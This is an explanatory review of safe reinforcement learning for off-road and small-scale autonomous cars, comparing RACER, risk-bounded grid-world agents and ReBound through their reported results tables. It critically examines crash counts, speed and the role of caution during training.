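Stachowicz and Levine first compared methods on two kinds of simulated off-road terrain. The table shows rollovers during 250,000 training steps and the final speed in metres per second, averaged over five runs. The safety critic excludes actions with a high estimated chance of failure, much like the constraint methods in the previous section. WCSAC maximises CVaR but assumes that returns follow a normal distribution.

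| Method | Flat: rollovers | Flat: speed | Bumpy: rollovers | Bumpy: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| SAC with a learned failure penalty | 273 | 5.93 | 315 | 4.24 |
| Safety critic | 245 | 5.91 | 265 | 3.99 |
| WCSAC | 253 | 2.33 | 445 | 3.85 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| RACER without its treatment of ignorance | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without the changing speed limit | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

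Compared with SAC, RACER reduced rollovers by 76 per cent on flat ground and 72 per cent on bumpy ground, and its final speed was 16 and 9 per cent higher, respectively. The safety critic may have done worse than it could have because it had to learn from scratch while already restricting the car, whereas its designers trained it with earlier data that included failures.

The last two rows each show RACER with one part removed. Without the changing speed limit, RACER kept about four fifths of the reduction in rollovers and drove slightly faster. The limit therefore prevented crashes, mostly early in training, but didn't make the final policy faster. Removing the treatment of ignorance increased rollovers even more. Stachowicz and Levine write that this change also reduced final speed, but in their table it did so only on flat ground.

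Another test used a simulated running robot that had to stay upright. RACER fell 11 times, compared with 152 for SAC, and ran faster. However, MPPI, a planning method that uses a learned model to try out many possible action sequences, fell only once. The table lists the same speed (9.61) and standard deviation (1.17) for MPPI and RACER, which may be a copying error.

SAC and RACER differ in too many ways for this comparison to show what CVaR contributes. Stachowicz and Levine tested this more directly by changing only the level of risk aversion. They compared a risk-neutral agent, which maximised the average of all returns, with agents that maximised the average of the worst 50, 30, 10, 5 or 1 per cent. The 10 per cent agent reached a higher final speed than the risk-neutral agent, with far fewer failures. At 5 and 1 per cent, speed fell sharply.

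These results are good evidence that moderate caution helped in these simulations, and they show that too much can prevent the car from learning to drive fast. They don't separate CVaR's effect on the actor from its effect on the speed limit, because the actor and the limit follow the same objective.

### The test on a real car

The physical car was a tenth of full size and drove a figure-eight course marked by GPS checkpoints. It was rewarded for its speed towards the next checkpoint. Stachowicz and Levine compared RACER with the learning algorithm from *FastRLAP* (2023), an earlier system designed to learn fast driving on a real car in 10 to 20 minutes. Training in this comparison also took about 20 minutes.

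| Result | FastRLAP's algorithm | RACER |
|---|---|---|
| Failures during training | 4 | 2 |
| Failures above 2 m/s | 2 | 0 |
| Final lap time | 5.9 s | 5.2 s |
| Final speed | 2.92 m/s | 3.32 m/s |

The final speed was 14 per cent higher. According to the paper's introduction, RACER cut failures by more than half, but in the table they fall by exactly half, from four to two. These counts are too small to establish a difference in safety. If each of the six failures had been equally likely with either method, RACER would have had two or fewer about a third of the time.

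The absence of failures above 2 metres per second fits the design, since the low starting limit makes early mistakes happen at low speed. The limit could reduce damage even if the number of crashes stayed the same. But with only two fast failures in the comparison, this result also needs a larger test.

### Estimating the danger of nearby states

RACER has to infer danger from returns. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, estimate it directly for agents in small grid worlds. Their agent can tell which nearby squares are unsafe, but it doesn't know how reliably its actions move it in the intended direction. It counts where each action has led and uses the counts to estimate

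risk of an action = sum over next states of (probability of reaching the state × lowest risk from there)

An unsafe state has a risk of 1. The calculation looks only a few steps ahead and assumes that the agent will choose the safest action at every later step.

The agent also estimates the variance of this risk, which reflects how little data it has. It then compares an upper estimate with a fixed limit:

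upper estimate = average estimated risk + √(variance × C/(1 − C))

C, the confidence the agent requires, falls as the agent visits a state more often. Suppose an action has five possible results, one of which is unsafe. The agent starts as though it had seen the intended result 12 times and each of the others once. Its average estimate of the risk is 6.25 per cent, but its upper estimate at 90 per cent confidence is about 24 per cent. After 84 more tries that all go as intended, the average estimate falls to 1 per cent and the upper estimate to 4 per cent.

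The agent chooses among the actions whose upper estimate of risk is within the limit, favouring those with high reward. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest average estimated risk. Mitta and colleagues tested this on a slippery bridge where 4 per cent of moves went in a wrong direction. The table gives averages over ten agents.

| Initial knowledge of movements | Risk limit | Crossings | Failures | Episodes |
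|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 404 | 54 | 500 |
| None | 1% | 506 | 418 | 1,500 |
| Weak | 1% | 385 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Accurate | 1% | 407 | 14 | 500 |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 421 | 1.1 | 500 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | No limit | 415 | 991 | 1,500 |

The 1 per cent limit worked badly when the agent started with no knowledge. Near an unsafe square, every action seemed too dangerous at first, so the agent picked one at random. If that action turned out well, its estimated risk fell below that of the others, and the agent repeated it on every later visit. One agent spent much of its time standing still until it happened to slip. This is the same trap as in the earlier two-action example, except that here the agent neglects actions because it overestimates their risk.

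At the same limit, the agent with weak knowledge had fewer failures than the agent with accurate knowledge. The accurate agent estimated a 1 per cent chance of slipping into an adjacent unsafe square, which was just within its limit, so it often walked beside such squares. The agent with weak knowledge overestimated this chance at 6.25 per cent and stayed farther away. But when diagonal moves were added, the agent with weak knowledge and a 1 per cent limit made only about 18 crossings in 500 episodes. The right limit therefore depends on both the agent's initial beliefs and the task.

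In a small version of *Pacman*, agents that looked two steps ahead failed 77 times before they reached a 75 per cent success rate, and those that looked three steps ahead failed 68 times. Ordinary Q-learning never won in 1,500 episodes. Looking further ahead may have helped the agent avoid dead ends, but Mitta and colleagues note that it also raises every risk estimate, so it may simply work like a stricter limit.

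Unlike RACER's single speed limit, this method can permit an action in one place and exclude it in another. But it needs to recognise unsafe states in advance, and it keeps separate counts for every state and action, which isn't practical for a car with continuous speeds and positions. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) uses an ensemble of neural-network critics to estimate danger instead. Their target is

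(1 − gamma) × danger at the next state + gamma × the larger of that danger and the estimated later danger

Because the target takes the larger value instead of adding costs together, many safe steps can't cancel out one dangerous state.

### Why fewer crashes might improve learning

Stachowicz and Levine suggest that a critic learns faster when its data contains fewer crashes. A neural network has limited capacity, and rare, very low returns may take up much of it. They also suggest that ordinary critics perform worse because squared-error training reacts strongly to such outliers. This sensitivity might explain part of SAC's disadvantage, but it doesn't explain why moderately cautious versions of RACER beat the risk-neutral one, which used the same kind of critic and training loss.

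The paper's ablations don't show a simple link between crashes and speed. On flat ground, the car without a changing speed limit rolled over 57 per cent more often than the car with full RACER, but its final speed was slightly higher. On bumpy ground, removing the part of RACER that accounts for what the car hasn't yet learned increased rollovers by 65 per cent and left speed unchanged.

Fewer failures can also give the agent longer periods of useful practice. In the bridge task, ordinary Q-learning fell so often at first that it rarely reached the bridge, let alone the reward beyond it. That agent stored a separate value for each state and action, so limited network capacity can't have been the cause. One could test the hypothesis about critics by training them on driving data that differ only in the number of crashes and comparing how accurately they predict ordinary returns.

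*ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) gives more direct evidence that crashes are hard for critics to learn. It compares a critic's predictions with actual returns on a simulated copy of a small indoor track. Just before a collision, the true return fell sharply but an ordinary critic's estimate fell much less, even though accuracy matters most there for a fast car.

Their remedy changes how the critic accounts for a crash. Most methods treat a collision as the end of the return, even if the car will reverse away from the wall and continue. ReBound uses the target

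reward + gamma^(1 + recovery steps) × value after recovery

In the simulated track, the return far from a collision was about 26. Recovery took 38 steps on average, or about two seconds. With gamma at 0.99, this delay reduces the value of later driving by about a third, or about 8. Honda and colleagues also subtract a penalty for the collision, which is 2 at a speed of 2 metres per second. An ordinary critic would subtract the whole 26 as well as the penalty, although nobody chose to penalise crashes that heavily.

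Reducing the consequences of crashes led to fewer of them. On three simulated courses, the share of test episodes that ended in a collision fell from 70 to 3 per cent, from 87 to 30 per cent and from 73 to 33 per cent, and returns rose. But when the researchers treated recovery as taking no time, every test episode ended in a collision, so the critic needs to account for the real consequences of a crash.

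The improvement also depended on subtracting the average reward from each step's reward, which keeps the value estimates from becoming too large. Without this adjustment, ReBound earned less than the ordinary method on all three courses. ReBound helped SAC on only two of the three, so correcting the target doesn't improve every learning algorithm.

Honda and colleagues trained each method once on a real tenth-scale car. When the car could recover from collisions and continue, it averaged 2.00 metres per second with ReBound and 1.36 with the ordinary method. The ReBound car was faster than the alternatives but still far from reliable. After further training on a second course with a 40-metre lap, it averaged only about 20 metres per test episode.

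ReBound assumes that every crash is recoverable. Soft barriers and a small car made this assumption reasonable indoors, but an off-road rollover may require human help and can break the vehicle. Preventing such crashes remains necessary even if the critic could learn from them accurately.

### Depending on behaviour already known to be safe

RACER needs a set of actions that are safe from the start. Driving slowly is a reasonable choice on an empty off-road course, but it could cause a collision on a motorway. Stachowicz and Levine acknowledge that RACER still fails and has no safety guarantee, which they consider necessary for full-scale autonomous driving. Even in the flat simulation, RACER rolled over about once every 3,600 steps.

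Other systems start from a complete safe policy instead of a low speed. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) did this on a real race car, using a policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving. The car reached near-optimal performance and stayed within its safety constraint throughout learning. In simulation, more pessimism made the agent keep to the constraint more reliably but explore less, the same kind of trade-off as with RACER's risk levels. *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025) also trained on a physical car and, as Honda and colleagues describe, used a separate controller to bring it back after events such as leaving the track.

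*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) separates learning about safety from pursuing reward. The agent first explores only states it can certify as safe, preferring uncertain ones that may let it certify more. Once the remaining uncertainty is low enough, it pursues reward within the certified area. It can then be optimistic about reward while staying cautious about danger. The certificates rely on assumptions about how safety in one state carries over to others. RACER does not make these assumptions, but it also does not certify states as safe.

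Researchers can also train a policy for rough ground without using the vehicle itself. *TADPO* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a policy entirely in simulation, which then drove a full-scale off-road vehicle around obstacles and through corners at speed without further adjustment. This avoided crashing the real vehicle during training, but it doesn't show that a full-scale vehicle could safely learn from its own driving, as the tenth-scale cars did.
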